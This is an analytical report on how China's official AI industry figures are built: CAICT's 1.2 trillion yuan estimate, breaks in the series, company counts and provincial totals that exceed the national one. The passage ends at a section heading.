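Chinese industry's value added in 2025 was 41.68 trillion yuan, or 30 percent of GDP. Dividing its revenue by GDP instead would put its share at 99 percent and leave almost nothing for farming, shops, banks, hospitals or construction. That revenue figure comes from the Bureau's communiqué, which reports that China's larger industrial firms made 7.40 trillion yuan in profit, or 5.31 percent of their revenue, so their revenue must have been about 139 trillion yuan.

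In software, too, revenue is much larger than value added. Software and IT service firms earned 15.48 trillion yuan in software revenue, equal to 11 percent of GDP. The wider sector that includes these firms and telecommunications had value added of 7.06 trillion yuan, or 5 percent of GDP.

Value added was about 30 percent of revenue in industry and 46 percent in software, which allows a rough estimate for AI. If AI firms resemble industrial firms, CAICT's 1.2 trillion yuan would include about 360 billion yuan of value added, or 0.26 percent of GDP. If they resemble software firms, it would include about 550 billion, or 0.39 percent. Both ratios are probably somewhat high, because the value-added figures cover more businesses than the revenue figures. AI firms could also differ from both groups. A successful chip designer, for example, might keep a much larger share of its revenue as value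 added.

None of these percentages measures how much AI contributes to the economy as a whole. When a steelworks uses AI to save fuel, the gain counts toward the steel industry's value added, while the AI industry's figure includes only what the steelworks paid for the system.

### The two standards CAICT has drafted

MIIT's draft plan for industry standards, dated March 2025, lists two projects that match the standards CAICT says it has led. One is a "reference for defining the boundary of the AI industry" (人工智能产业边界界定参考), and the other is a "method for identifying AI companies" (人工智能企业认定方法). MIIT gave each project 12 months.

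MIIT's plan lists the same four drafters for both: CAICT, a Beijing information technology development centre, the Jiangsu AI society and Shenzhen's AI industry association. None of them is a statistical office or an AI company, although the plan lists dozens of companies as drafters of some of the technical standards in the same batch. MIIT's committee on AI standards is responsible for the pair, and the plan for setting up that committee places its secretariat at CAICT. CAICT, which estimates the industry's size, therefore also leads the drafting of the industry's definition and hosts the committee that oversees that definition.

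Xinhua says the standards should give statistics, policy and business a common basis, but it didn't mention in its August 2026 report that MIIT had issued them. Neither standard's text appears to be public, so the tests a product or company must pass are unknown.

A good boundary standard would specify whether a phone with an AI assistant counts, and at what price. It could also specify which chips count, for example by including processors designed for AI and excluding general-purpose memory. The company standard could set a minimum share of revenue, staff or research spending that must come from AI, and specify whether a large group counts as one company or each subsidiary counts separately. If CAICT published such rules with its estimates, outsiders could check the estimates against company accounts.

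The standards alone won't end the disagreements. Both are recommended rather than mandatory, so local bodies may keep their own definitions. Suzhou's AI industry association was drafting a separate guide to grading AI companies in July 2025. A clear boundary also wouldn't stop CAICT from counting the same chip several times, because that depends on how it adds up revenue within the boundary.

If CAICT adopted new rules for defining the industry and applied them only from that year on, the industry could appear to jump or shrink because the definition had changed. To keep its growth rates meaningful, CAICT would have to recalculate earlier years under the new rules, including the 1.2 trillion yuan estimate for 2025.

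## How the official figure developed and what targets it is set against

CAICT's series probably jumped in this way once already, between its figures for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 total has hardly changed by comparison. CAICT first forecast it before the year ended, and officials have cited the same threshold of 1.2 trillion yuan since.

### A year of the same number

Xinhua reported on 15 December 2025 that CAICT had presented its forecast at an industry forum in Beijing. Eleven days later, MIIT gave a lower threshold of 1 trillion yuan at its year-end conference, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trln yuan in 2025* (2025).

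| Date | Who gave the figure | Name for the industry | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | CAICT | Core AI industry | Forecast of more than 1.2 trillion yuan |
| 26 December 2025 | MIIT conference | Core AI industry | More than 1 trillion |
| January 2026 | CAICT's annual report | Core AI industry | Forecast of more than 1.2 trillion |
| 21 January 2026 | Zhang Yunming, vice minister | Core AI industry | More than 1.2 trillion, an estimate by "relevant institutions" |
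| 5 March 2026 | Li Lecheng, minister | Core AI industry | More than 1.2 trillion |
| 3 August 2026 | CAICT | AI industry | More than 1.2 trillion, up 40 percent |
| 19 October 2026 | Wei Wei, MIIT department head | Core AI industry | More than 1.2 trillion, "according to calculations" |
| 2 December 2026 | State broadcaster, from a conference | Core AI industry | More than 1.2 trillion "at present" |

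The conference figure is consistent with the forecast, since any total above 1.2 trillion yuan is also above 1 trillion. MIIT may have been cautious with five days of the year left.

The wording became firmer over the winter, although the number stayed the same. In January, Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reported Zhang saying that the industry "was expected to exceed" 1.2 trillion yuan. By March, Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reported Li's figure as the industry's value for the year, without that qualification.

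None of these reports mentions a new measurement between January and March. Companies listed in mainland China have until the end of April to publish their annual reports, so most of the accounts needed for a careful revenue total weren't yet public. CAICT could have used surveys or quarterly results instead, but Li was most likely repeating the December forecast in the past tense.

The August figure is more likely to be a new calculation. CAICT could have used the annual reports by then, and the China News Service reported a growth rate and a breakdown by layer that the earlier statements lacked. The small mismatch between CAICT's layer shares and its 2024 amounts also suggests someone had reworked the data.

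The threshold doesn't show whether the result differed from the forecast. If CAICT rounds down to the nearest 100 billion yuan, "more than 1.2 trillion" covers everything up to 1.3 trillion, so a forecast of 1.21 trillion and a later result of 1.27 trillion would be reported the same way.

Officials kept using the older version after August. The day after CAICT's release, 张 (2026) credited the 1.2 trillion yuan to MIIT in *人工智能技术产业迎来爆发式增长*, an article for People's Posts and Telecommunications News, and paired it with the company count from Li's March statement rather than CAICT's newer one. 陈 reported that in October Wei Wei, head of MIIT's science and technology department, attributed the total only to "calculations".

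There are therefore at most two estimates, a forecast from late 2025 and a recalculation published in August, and CAICT probably made both.

CAICT switched from "core AI industry" to "AI industry" in August, but it seems to have measured the same thing, since it had already used both names for its 2024 total. If the August figure had also covered AI-related industries, it should have been several times larger.

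### Errors in the retelling

赛迪智库 dated the 2024 total of 900 billion yuan to September 2025. An October 2025 Xinhua report helps explain why. It gave revenue for 2024 alongside the number of companies as of September 2025, and 赛迪智库 apparently applied the September date to both. Readers who compare the misdated total with the full-year 2025 figure of 1.2 trillion yuan could wrongly conclude that the industry grew by a third in three months.

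*AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (China Daily, February 2026) gave 1.2 trillion yuan as a forecast for 2026 rather than an estimate for 2025, with growth of nearly 30 percent, and credited the National Bureau of Statistics. Growth of 30 percent would put the 2025 total at about 923 billion yuan, which is close to CAICT's total for 2024. The newspaper most likely took a forecast for 2025 and dated it a year too late. If 2026 were correct, the industry would have grown only slightly in 2025, and the vice minister's statement three weeks earlier would have been wrong.

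Growth of "nearly 30 percent" is also too low for 2025, because a 30 percent increase from 907.9 billion yuan gives 1.18 trillion, just short of 1.2 trillion.

CAICT's figure of 40 percent growth is consistent with the rounded totals of 0.9 trillion and 1.2 trillion yuan, although dividing one by the other gives only 33 percent. Both totals are minimums, so their ratio doesn't set a lower or upper limit on growth. From a base of 907.9 billion yuan, a total between 1.2 trillion and 1.3 trillion means growth of 32 to 43 percent.

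Reporters also changed what the number measures. *China's AI sector tops $165 billion in 2025, minister says* (Zhang, 2026) reported the figure from Li's March remarks as the "output" of the core industry. Qazinform's *China's AI industry hits 1.2 tln yuan in 2025, says minister*, which drew on CGTN, dropped "core" and "more than" and said the output value of the whole sector had "reached" 1.2 trillion yuan. An older China Banking News article had called CAICT's 2022 figure "added value", the most misleading of these labels because it could lead readers to divide the figure by GDP.

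### The break before 2024

CAICT's 2024 figures imply that the industry was worth about 730 billion yuan in 2023, but the figure circulating in 2024 was much lower. *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) cites a June 2024 report that put it at 578.4 billion yuan, up 13.9 percent.

CAICT put the core industry at 508 billion yuan in 2022, according to 央视网's *我国已发布超10亿参数规模大模型79个* (2023), and growth of 13.9 percent from there gives 578.6 billion, almost exactly the 578.4 billion figure for 2023. Either CAICT produced the 2023 figure itself or another institution built on CAICT's 2022 figure.

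China Banking News reported CAICT's growth rate for 2022 as 18 percent, which implies about 431 billion yuan for 2021. That agrees with Asia News Network's *AI gaining more ground in China* (2022), which put the core industry at more than 400 billion yuan in November 2022.

| Year | Figure from the time (billion yuan) | Growth reported | Figure implied by the next year's growth (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
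| 2021 | – | – | 431 |
| 2022 | 508 | 18% | 508 |
| 2023 | 578.4 | 13.9% | About 730 |
| 2024 | 907.9 | 24% | About 910 |
| 2025 | More than 1,200 | 40% | – |

The two figures for 2023 differ by about 150 billion yuan, or 26 percent. Comparing the 2024 total with the old 2023 figure gives growth of 57 percent instead of 24. CAICT must have used a higher 2023 total when it calculated growth for 2024, but it doesn't appear to have published the revision or a reason for it.

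Better data might explain part of the difference. But the June 2024 report came out after listed companies had published their 2023 results, so late accounts alone are unlikely to have added a quarter to the total. A wider definition or a different way of dividing company revenue seems more likely.

A wider definition would have had the most room to add revenue in the application layer. CAICT's 2024 amounts and growth rates imply that applications were worth about 501 billion yuan in 2023, the foundation layer 201 billion, and models and frameworks 27 billion. The figure for applications equals 87 percent of the whole industry's 2023 value as measured at the time. If the other two layers were the same size under the old method, applications would have been worth only about 350 billion, and the new method would have added 150 billion. The AI phones, computers and connected vehicles that CAICT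 said drove the layer in 2024 are obvious candidates for what was added, though no published document confirms this.

Another possible explanation for the much lower 2024 figure from CNNIC, more than 700 billion yuan, is that CNNIC kept to the narrower definition used before this break. The old series would have reached 717 billion yuan if it had grown by 24 percent that year.

Some figures from the period belong to neither series. A January 2024 outlook in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, *人工智能产业将保持高速增长态势* (2024), put the core industry at 500 billion yuan in 2023, slightly less than CAICT's total for 2022. This was probably the 2022 total, rounded and given a later date, since the outlook appeared only two weeks into the new year. The outlook also included a forecast from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan of 799.3 billion yuan for China's AI market in 2024, which falls between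 the old series and the new one.

The break in the series most affects estimates of long-term growth. Comparing 431 billion yuan in 2021 with the rebuilt figure of 1.27 trillion in 2025 implies that the industry nearly tripled, growing by an average of 31 percent a year. Compounding the four annual growth rates implies that it grew to 2.3 times its 2021 size, or by 24 percent a year. The lower rate is the better guide because each annual rate should compare two years measured in the same way.

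### The targets in the 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, set minimum targets for the industry's size in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) gives them as follows.

| Target year | Core AI industry (billion yuan) | Related industries (trillion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 | 1 |
| 2025 | 400 | 5 |
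| 2030 | 1,000 | 10 |

The plan didn't give the core industry's size at the time the targets were set. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) used an outside estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017, which made the 2020 target a tenfold increase. That estimate can't have covered the same activity as CAICT's series. If it had, the industry would have more than doubled every year on average to reach 431 billion yuan in 2021, and its growth would then have slowed abruptly to 18 percent.

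By CAICT's count, the industry passed the 2025 target in 2021. It almost certainly met the 2020 target too, since even if it had doubled in 2021, it would have been worth about 215 billion yuan in 2020.

On the same count, the industry passed the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan in 2025, but this claim depends more on how the industry is defined. Applying CAICT's growth rates of 24 and 40 percent to the old 2023 figure of 578.4 billion yuan gives about 1 trillion yuan for 2025, too close to the target to say whether the industry had passed it. This calculation assumes that the narrower industry grew as fast as the wider one, which may not be true.

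The revision therefore changes the result less than its size suggests. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, expects the core industry to grow by more than 30 percent in 2026, 张 reported. At that rate, even the old series would reach about 1.3 trillion yuan this year. Whether China meets the target in 2025 or 2026 may depend on the wider definition, but either date would be years ahead of schedule.

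A much narrower definition could still overturn that. Removing about 275 billion yuan, or two-fifths of the application layer, would bring the 2025 total below 1 trillion yuan. If CAICT currently counts the full price of a phone or car with AI, counting only what buyers pay for the AI might remove that much. But the planners' view of AI included hardware. Caixin Global noted that the State Council wanted to build up world-leading companies in self-driving cars, robots and wearable devices. Including such products is consistent with the plan, but including the full price of an ordinary phone with an AI assistant is harder to defend.

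In January 2024 the research firm CCID Consulting expected that China's AI industry would not reach 1.73 trillion yuan until 2035, according to Fan (2024). That forecast implied growth of less than 10 percent a year from the 578.4 billion yuan then on record for 2023. If the industry grows by 30 percent in 2026, CAICT's series will reach about 1.66 trillion yuan, close to the level CCID expected nine years later. Part of this apparent underestimate comes from the change in the series, and CCID may also have defined the industry differently.

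### The forecast of 10 trillion yuan

China's National Data Administration, which coordinates data policy, expects AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan by the end of the 2026–2030 five-year plan, Zhang reported. That figure covers a wider category than CAICT's 1.2 trillion yuan, so the gap between them isn't a forecast of eightfold growth in five years.

The 10 trillion yuan figure matches the State Council's 2017 target for related industries in both amount and year. The core industry is about five years ahead of the plan, while the related industries are expected only to meet their target on schedule.

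The ratio between the two categories has also changed. The 2017 targets put related industries at 12.5 times the size of the core in 2025 and 10 times in 2030. If the core grew from the rebuilt 2025 total by 15 percent a year, half the rate the planning agency expects for 2026, it would reach about 2.6 trillion yuan in 2030. The target of 10 trillion yuan for related industries would then be less than four times the size of the core.

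One possible reason is that "core" now includes products such as phones and cars, which the 2017 planners would have put under related industries. The data agency may also have carried over the old target instead of making a new calculation, or it may expect far more than 10 trillion, since that figure is also a minimum. Without a published list of related industries, nobody outside the agency can tell which explanation is right.

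### Why the first half of 2026 shouldn't be doubled

The newest official figure is MIIT's estimate that the core AI industry exceeded 750 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. Yao Jia, a deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department, gave it on 24 November at a press conference on AI standards (王 and 曹, 2026, *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元*). It may still change, because she described it as "expected" as well as calculated, even though the half-year had ended almost five months earlier.

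Doubling it gives 1.5 trillion yuan for 2026, 18 percent more than the rebuilt total for 2025. That growth rate would be down from 40 percent and below the planning agency's forecast of more than 30 percent.

The slowdown may not be real, because a growing industry normally produces more in the second half of the year than in the first. With steady growth of 30 percent a year, the second half would be about 14 percent larger. That growth would bring the 2026 total to 1.66 trillion yuan, with roughly 775 billion in the first half and 885 billion in the second, which is compatible with the first-half figure of "more than 750 billion".

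Sales may also be concentrated late in the year, when companies and government offices use up their budgets, which would make the first half smaller still. The estimate could cover a slightly different set of products from CAICT's 2025 total, because the government introduced its grades for AI devices in May 2026. A figure for the first half of 2025, calculated the same way, would give a proper growth rate, but Yao didn't provide one.

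## The count of 6,600 companies and the 15 percent share

王 and 曹 also quoted Yao as saying at that press conference that China had more than 6,600 "core enterprises" (核心企业) in AI. The number matches CAICT's June count, which was 15 percent of the world total. CAICT had given the same share nine months earlier, when it counted about 5,300 Chinese firms. China's count rose by a quarter in that time, so the world count must have risen about as fast.

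Such a rise could come from new companies, a database that covers more of the existing ones, or a looser definition of an AI company. CAICT's own figures suggest that new companies don't account for all of it.

### How the count grew

CAICT has counted AI companies worldwide since at least 2019. Its 2024 white paper on the digital economy put the total at nearly 30,000, with 34 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China, according to China Daily's *China home to over one-third of world's AI large language models* (2024). China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) gives more than 35,000 for July 2025. In the table, the counts for October 2024 and March 2026 come from MIIT, and the others come from CAICT. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the other two in its row.

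| Date of count | Chinese AI firms | World total | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 1,189 | 5,386 | 22%* |
| Early 2024 | About 4,500* | Nearly 30,000 | 15% |
| October 2024 | More than 4,500 | – | – |
| July 2025 | More than 5,100 | More than 35,000 | 15%* |
| September 2025 | More than 5,300 | About 35,000* | 15% |
| September 2025 (later report) | 6,003 | 37,664 | 16% |
| End of 2025 | More than 6,000 | – | – |
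| March 2026 | More than 6,200 | – | – |
| June 2026 | More than 6,600 | About 44,000* | 15% |

The calculated world totals are rough because CAICT rounds the share. Any share from 14.5 to 15.5 percent rounds to 15, so the June 2026 total could be between 42,600 and 45,500. Growth since September 2025 could then be between 16 and 33 percent.

The Chinese count rose by about 100 firms a month between July and September 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. In the last three months of 2025 it rose by about 700, more than twice that pace. Nothing obvious happened in those months that would have caused a brief surge in new companies.

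### Two counts for the same month

CAICT has given two different counts of Chinese AI firms for September 2025. Xinhua reported the first, more than 5,300, on 1 October. *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026) cites a later CAICT report with a count of 6,003 in China, 13,725 in the United States and 37,664 worldwide.

The count of 6,003 also fits the "more than 6,000" that CAICT's January report gives for the end of 2025. CAICT may have made one count and given it two dates. If September is the right date, the jump at the end of 2025 was a recount of existing firms, and the Chinese total hardly grew in those three months. A December date would leave the jump unexplained.

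A recount seems more likely. A start-up appears in few records until it hires people, raises money or sells something, so any database finds some firms months after they open. CAICT could also have relaxed its criteria for including a company. The later report raised the Chinese total by about 13 percent but the world total by only about 7 percent, so whatever CAICT changed affected China more than other countries.

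The Chinese count grew by 25 percent in the nine months to June 2026 if measured from 5,300 firms, but by only 10 percent if measured from 6,003. The world total grew by about 17 percent from the higher base, so China's share would have slipped from 16 percent to 15 instead of holding steady.

### What CAICT counts as an AI company

CAICT does not appear to have published the sources for its world database or its criteria for including a company. The 2019 count covered "active" companies, but reports of the later counts do not use that word. The draft standard for identifying AI companies may eventually provide criteria for China, but CAICT would still need to apply them to tens of thousands of firms abroad.

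It most likely relies on commercial databases for those. Its five leading countries by number of firms are the United States, China, Britain, India and Canada. Germany and Japan are missing, although Tong's article ranks them fourth and fifth by share of the global AI market. A search of mainly English-language company descriptions would produce a list like this. The list could also reflect a real difference between countries, if German and Japanese AI work happens mostly inside large, established manufacturers.

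MIIT's label for the firms also varies. In January 2026, 人民網日本語版 reported a vice minister's count of "AI-related companies", which sounds like the broadest group, while Yao's "core enterprises" in November sounds like the narrowest. Eight days after Yao, her superior, Wei Wei, called the same 6,600 simply AI enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

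The numbers belong to a single series, so Yao probably took "core" from the phrase "core AI industry" and wasn't describing a stricter count. If she did mean a stricter count, the 15 percent share would be valid only if CAICT had applied the same test to the roughly 37,000 other companies in its world total.

The June count was also becoming outdated by the time MIIT repeated it. At 100 new firms a month, the total would have reached about 7,100 by the end of November.

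### Companies that raised money

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field, offers an outside comparison. According to Our World in Data's *Newly-funded artificial intelligence companies* (2026), the index's investment data come from Quid, a data company that searches company descriptions and websites for keywords and counts firms that raised more than $1.5 million. Each annual figure covers newly funded companies, so the 2025 total leaves out a profitable firm that raised no money that year.

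Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 3,499 such companies worldwide in 2025, up 71 percent. MUFG's bank newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces the 2024 figures from the previous edition of the AI Index.

| Country | Newly funded in 2024 | Newly funded in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,073 | 1,953 |
| United Kingdom | 116 | 172 |
| China | 98 | 161 |
| World | 2,049 | 3,499 |

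China's share was under 5 percent in both years, a third of its share in CAICT's count. Some of that gap arises because Quid tracks only certain kinds of funding. Stanford HAI warns that the data leave out government guidance funds, which are state-run and put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The data also leave out companies that fund their AI work from other profits.

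MUFG's chart goes back to 2013, and adding up its annual figures gives a cumulative total to compare with CAICT's. This total is an upper limit on the number of different companies, because Quid may list a firm in more than one year.

| Quid's running total since 2013 | CAICT's world count |
|---|---|
| 4,564 by the end of 2018 | 5,386 in March 2019 |
| 12,536 by the end of 2023 | Nearly 30,000 in early 2024 |
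| 18,084 by the end of 2025 | About 44,000 in June 2026 |

In 2019 CAICT's count was only slightly larger than Quid's running total. Over the next five years Quid's total nearly tripled, while CAICT's more than quintupled. CAICT probably widened its coverage or loosened its criteria for including a company. The share of firms outside the United States and China rose from 38 to 51 percent, which is consistent with CAICT searching more countries. A surge of small companies with no outside investors could also explain CAICT's faster growth, but it would have had to be very large.

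Since early 2024, Quid's total has grown 44 percent and CAICT's about 47 percent, which is decent evidence that most of the recent worldwide increase is real. The evidence is weaker for China, where Quid found only 161 newly funded companies in all of 2025, while CAICT's count rose by 1,300 in nine months.

### Companies in the business registry

Searches of China's business registry give far larger counts for robot and chip companies. China had more than 1 million "robot-related" companies at the end of 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *In 2025, the number of registered robot-related companies reached a record high* (2026), which cites Qichacha, a firm that makes registry records searchable. GMT8 Press' *By 2026, China has registered over 30,000 chip-related companies* (2026) gives Qichacha's total for chips as more than 410,000. These categories differ from AI, but CAICT's count of AI companies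 is less than 1 percent of the robot total.

Registry searches typically match a word in a company's name or its business scope, the list of activities that founders file when they register. Founders have good reason to make the list long, because adding activities is easy and saves them from amending it later. The results can include a shop that resells robot vacuum cleaners or a company that never opened for business. CAICT must be applying a much stricter test, whether or not it starts from the registry.

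China registered 373,000 companies in "strategic emerging and future industries" in the first four months of 2026, with AI and robotics leading the growth, according to market regulator data reported in *China's AI, robotics startups surge as Beijing pushes advanced industries* (Li, 2026).

With so many candidates, a small change in CAICT's test for inclusion could add hundreds of firms. Founders registered 275,000 robot-related companies in 2025 alone. If CAICT counted one in every 200 of them, its total would rise by almost 1,400, slightly more than the increase between September 2025 and June 2026.

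Local governments also publish their own counts. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Added Value of Beijing's Digital Economy Sector Reaches CNY 2 Trillion* (2025) reports more than 2,400 AI companies in the capital, with a core industry of more than 300 billion yuan. That is over half of the 4,500 firms MIIT had counted nationwide a few months earlier. In CAICT's 2019 data, Beijing had 39 percent of mainland China's AI companies. Its share may have grown since then, but it is at least as likely that the city uses a looser definition of an AI company than CAICT does. Beijing's figures imply average revenue of about 125 million yuan per firm, against roughly 200 million nationally, even though many of the largest AI companies are in Beijing.

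### What the count leaves out about size

A start-up with four employees counts as much as a company such as Baidu, so China's share of world AI depends heavily on the measure used.

| Measure | China's share of the world |
|---|---|
| AI "unicorns" (private firms worth over $1 billion), July 2025 | 26% |
| AI companies, June 2026 | 15% |
| AI market, from Tong's 2026 article | 10.6% |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 4.6% |
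| Private investment in AI, 2025 | 3.6% |

The unicorn share comes from CAICT's count of 71 Chinese firms among 271, and the last two rows come from Stanford HAI's data. China does best on unicorns and worst on investment. Unicorns are created by investment, but a company stays a unicorn for years after a funding round, while the investment figure covers a single year in which American companies received 83 percent of the money.

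Revenue averages roughly 200 million yuan per company, but China Daily reported in July 2025 that just over 300 listed companies earned about 70 percent of the industry's revenue.

At that share of CAICT's 2024 total of 907.9 billion yuan, the listed companies would have earned about 636 billion, or an average of 2.1 billion each. The other 4,800 or so firms in the July 2025 count would have earned the remaining 272 billion, or about 57 million each on average. A typical unlisted firm probably earned less than that, because Huawei and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are also unlisted and raise the average.

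The average can also give a false picture of growth, much of which almost certainly came from large companies that were already in the count. If the listed companies' revenue had stayed flat in 2025, everyone else's would have had to more than double to produce CAICT's total. Yet dividing the 2024 total by MIIT's 4,500 firms gives 202 million yuan per company, almost the same as for 2025, which makes it seem that the industry grew by adding companies while each stayed about the same size.

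Small firms affect the number of companies much more than the industry's total revenue. If CAICT tightened its criteria and dropped 1,000 companies with revenue of 5 million yuan each, its count would fall by 15 percent and its revenue total by 0.4 percent.

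## Provincial and city figures against the national total

CAICT found that Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong account for more than 80 percent of China's AI industry. Eighty percent of the rebuilt 2025 total of 1.27 trillion yuan is about 1.02 trillion, which leaves at most 255 billion for mainland China's other 26 provinces, regions and cities. But the five governments' own figures add up to about 2.15 trillion yuan.

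### Five local totals

Zhejiang, the province south of Shanghai, reports the largest figure, with core AI industry revenue of 713.1 billion yuan in 2025, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang sets 1.2t yuan AI industry target for 2030* (2026). Shanghai's figure is an estimate the city's economic commission gave in the first week of January, reported in the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). Beijing's comes from a late-November white paper covered by China Daily (2025). Guangdong's comes from a provincial planning official quoted in Li and Zheng's *Guangdong's AI industry exceeds 300 billion yuan, grows over 40 percent* (2026).

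The only figure for Shandong, more than 65 billion yuan, covers the first half of the year and comes from Haibao News' *Shandong to Reward and Subsidize Industry Large Models and Corpora* (2025). The table assumes this was 48 percent of the full-year total, as in Beijing.

| Place | 2025 figure (billion yuan) | Growth | What the government calls it | Percent of the rebuilt national total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
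| Zhejiang | 713.1 | 20% | Revenue of the core AI industry | 56 |
| Shanghai | More than 550, estimated | More than 30% | AI industry | 43 |
| Beijing | More than 450, forecast | 25% in the first half | Core AI industry | 35 |
| Guangdong | More than 300 | More than 40% | Core AI industry | 24 |
| Shandong | About 135, scaled up from the first half | – | Output value of the AI industry | 11 |
| Sum | About 2,150 | | | 169 |

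Zhejiang and Shanghai alone come to 1.26 trillion yuan, about equal to the national total. Forecasting errors can't explain the excess, because the five would still add up to 1.65 trillion if Beijing and Shanghai had each reached only half of what they expected. That sum leaves out Jiangsu, Anhui, Sichuan and every other province.

The company counts have the same problem. Zhejiang has 2,065 core AI companies and Beijing more than 2,500, while Shenzhen Government Online gives more than 2,000 for Guangdong. These add up to about 6,565, which would leave some 35 of CAICT's 6,600 companies for the rest of the country. But two business parks in Shanghai together house more than 700 AI businesses, according to China Daily's *City's economic engine developing rapidly and shows great promise* (2025).

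Local officials also state their shares of the national total, but they evidently use different totals. Guangdong officials describe the province's 300 billion yuan as roughly a quarter, which implies CAICT's total of 1.2 trillion. Wang (2026), citing Beijing's planning commission, reports that the capital's expected 450 billion yuan is about half, which implies a total of about 900 billion, CAICT's figure for 2024.

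Beijing also claimed half of the national total for 2024, with an AI industry of nearly 350 billion yuan, according to the city government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025). That implies a national total of about 700 billion yuan, which matches the figure from CNNIC, the internet information centre. Measured against CAICT's total of 907.9 billion, Beijing's share was 39 percent. Shandong put its half-year figure at about 9 percent of the country's, which implies a national total of roughly 720 billion yuan. That seems too high for the first half of 2025, since MIIT expected only a little over 750 billion for the first half of 2026. Shandong may have divided its own six-month output by the national output for a full year.

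### Wider definitions

CAICT almost certainly attributes much less to Zhejiang and Shanghai than they report. Tang names Guangdong second among the five leaders, Shanghai third and Zhejiang fourth. China's usual administrative order would put Guangdong last, so CAICT is probably ranking them by size. The third-largest place can hold at most a third of the total, and the fourth-largest at most a quarter. On CAICT's measure, Shanghai would then have at most 425 billion yuan and Zhejiang at most about 320 billion, less than half of what Zhejiang reports.

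The growth rates suggest that the difference comes from slower-growing business that the local totals include and CAICT leaves out. The AI industries of Zhejiang, Shanghai, Beijing and Guangdong together grew by about 27 percent in 2025, by their own figures, while CAICT's national total grew by 40 percent. If the five leaders' part of CAICT's total had also grown by only 27 percent, the rest of the country would have had to grow by about 140 percent, which is far less likely than a difference in coverage. Officials who simply exaggerated would have had little reason to report slower growth than the country as a whole.

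Two Shanghai documents support this reading. *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), the city's regulation on promoting the AI industry, defines the industry as AI hardware and software plus the related industries that grow when the economy, daily life and city government adopt AI. National officials count those related industries separately. The Shanghai Bureau of Statistics' *上海市三大先导产业统计分类（2022 版）* (2022) sets out how the city should count AI and two other favoured industries, which includes following the whole industrial chain and capturing closely related activities as fully as possible. Neither document mentions the 550 billion yuan, so linking them to that figure is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

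Shandong's targets illustrate how much the choice of what to count as core matters. The province aims for a core AI industry of more than 200 billion yuan by 2027 and related industries of more than 1 trillion, according to Haibao News' *Shandong Releases Action Plan for Development of AI Industry* (2025). Counting an eighth of the related industries as core would increase the core figure by more than 60 percent.

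The evidence for Zhejiang is thinner. The province may use something like the catalogue of whole industries by Zhu and colleagues, who probably tested it on Zhejiang's data. Zhejiang's core companies average 345 million yuan of revenue, compared with about 180 million in Beijing and 150 million in Guangdong, which would be consistent with a count that includes big electronics and internet businesses. But the count can't include all the revenue of such businesses, because Alibaba, based in the provincial capital, Hangzhou, has group revenue of about 1 trillion yuan a year, more than Zhejiang's entire figure.

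### Revenue of whole firms

Local governments also seem to count all the revenue of the firms they include. China Services Info describes Zhejiang's figure as the operating revenue of companies in the core AI industry. Shanghai's figure for the first quarter of 2025, 118 billion yuan, covered AI companies with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan, with no stated exclusion for their non-AI sales.

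Tianhe, a district of Guangzhou, gives the clearest wording for what its figure covers. *关于天河区人工智能产业发展工作情况的报告* (2025), a report to local legislators, puts the district's AI industry at 53.68 billion yuan in 2024, counted as the operating revenue of AI firms above the official size threshold. It lists NetEase, a games company, and XPeng, a carmaker, among local firms with registered AI models, but doesn't say whether the total includes them. If it does, a strict reading of the wording would also count their revenue from games and cars.

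Counting whole firms in the local figures would create a gap with the national figure only if CAICT counts less than the whole firm. The sources support the claim that local figures count whole firms, but they do not establish whether CAICT counts less.

### Sales that two places count

Many technology companies have their head offices in Beijing, and a head office often records revenue that its staff earned elsewhere. The city's information and software industry took in more than 3.7 trillion yuan in 2025, a quarter of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing's Information and Software Industry Revenue Accounts for a Quarter* (2026). Its value added was 1.2 trillion yuan, or 32 percent of revenue, compared with about 46 percent for software nationally. The lower ratio could mean that subsidiaries in other provinces did part of the work, or that Beijing's internet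 platforms spend more on advertising, content and computers.

Provincial figures can add up to more than the national total when two places count the same revenue. Suppose a Beijing company has a subsidiary in Hangzhou that sells 10 billion yuan of AI software. If Beijing's government uses the group's accounts and Zhejiang's uses the subsidiary's, they report 20 billion yuan between them, while a national count by company would include only 10 billion. Booking sales at head office doesn't cause this by itself, because it only moves revenue from one place to another.

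Nothing published shows how often this happens with AI, but figures within Guangdong may overlap. The mayor of Shenzhen reported nearly 270 billion yuan for AI and robotics together in 2025, or 90 percent of the province's AI total, according to GMT8 Press' *Shenzhen* (2026). Adding Tianhe's 2024 revenue brings the sum to over 320 billion, more than the provincial total, before counting the rest of Guangzhou or any other city in the province. But Shenzhen's figure includes robots that Guangdong may not class as AI, so differing definitions may again explain the discrepancy.

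Sales between AI firms inflate a national sum of revenues as much as they inflate the local totals, so they help explain the gap only if CAICT removes them from its estimate. It hasn't reported doing so.

### Local targets

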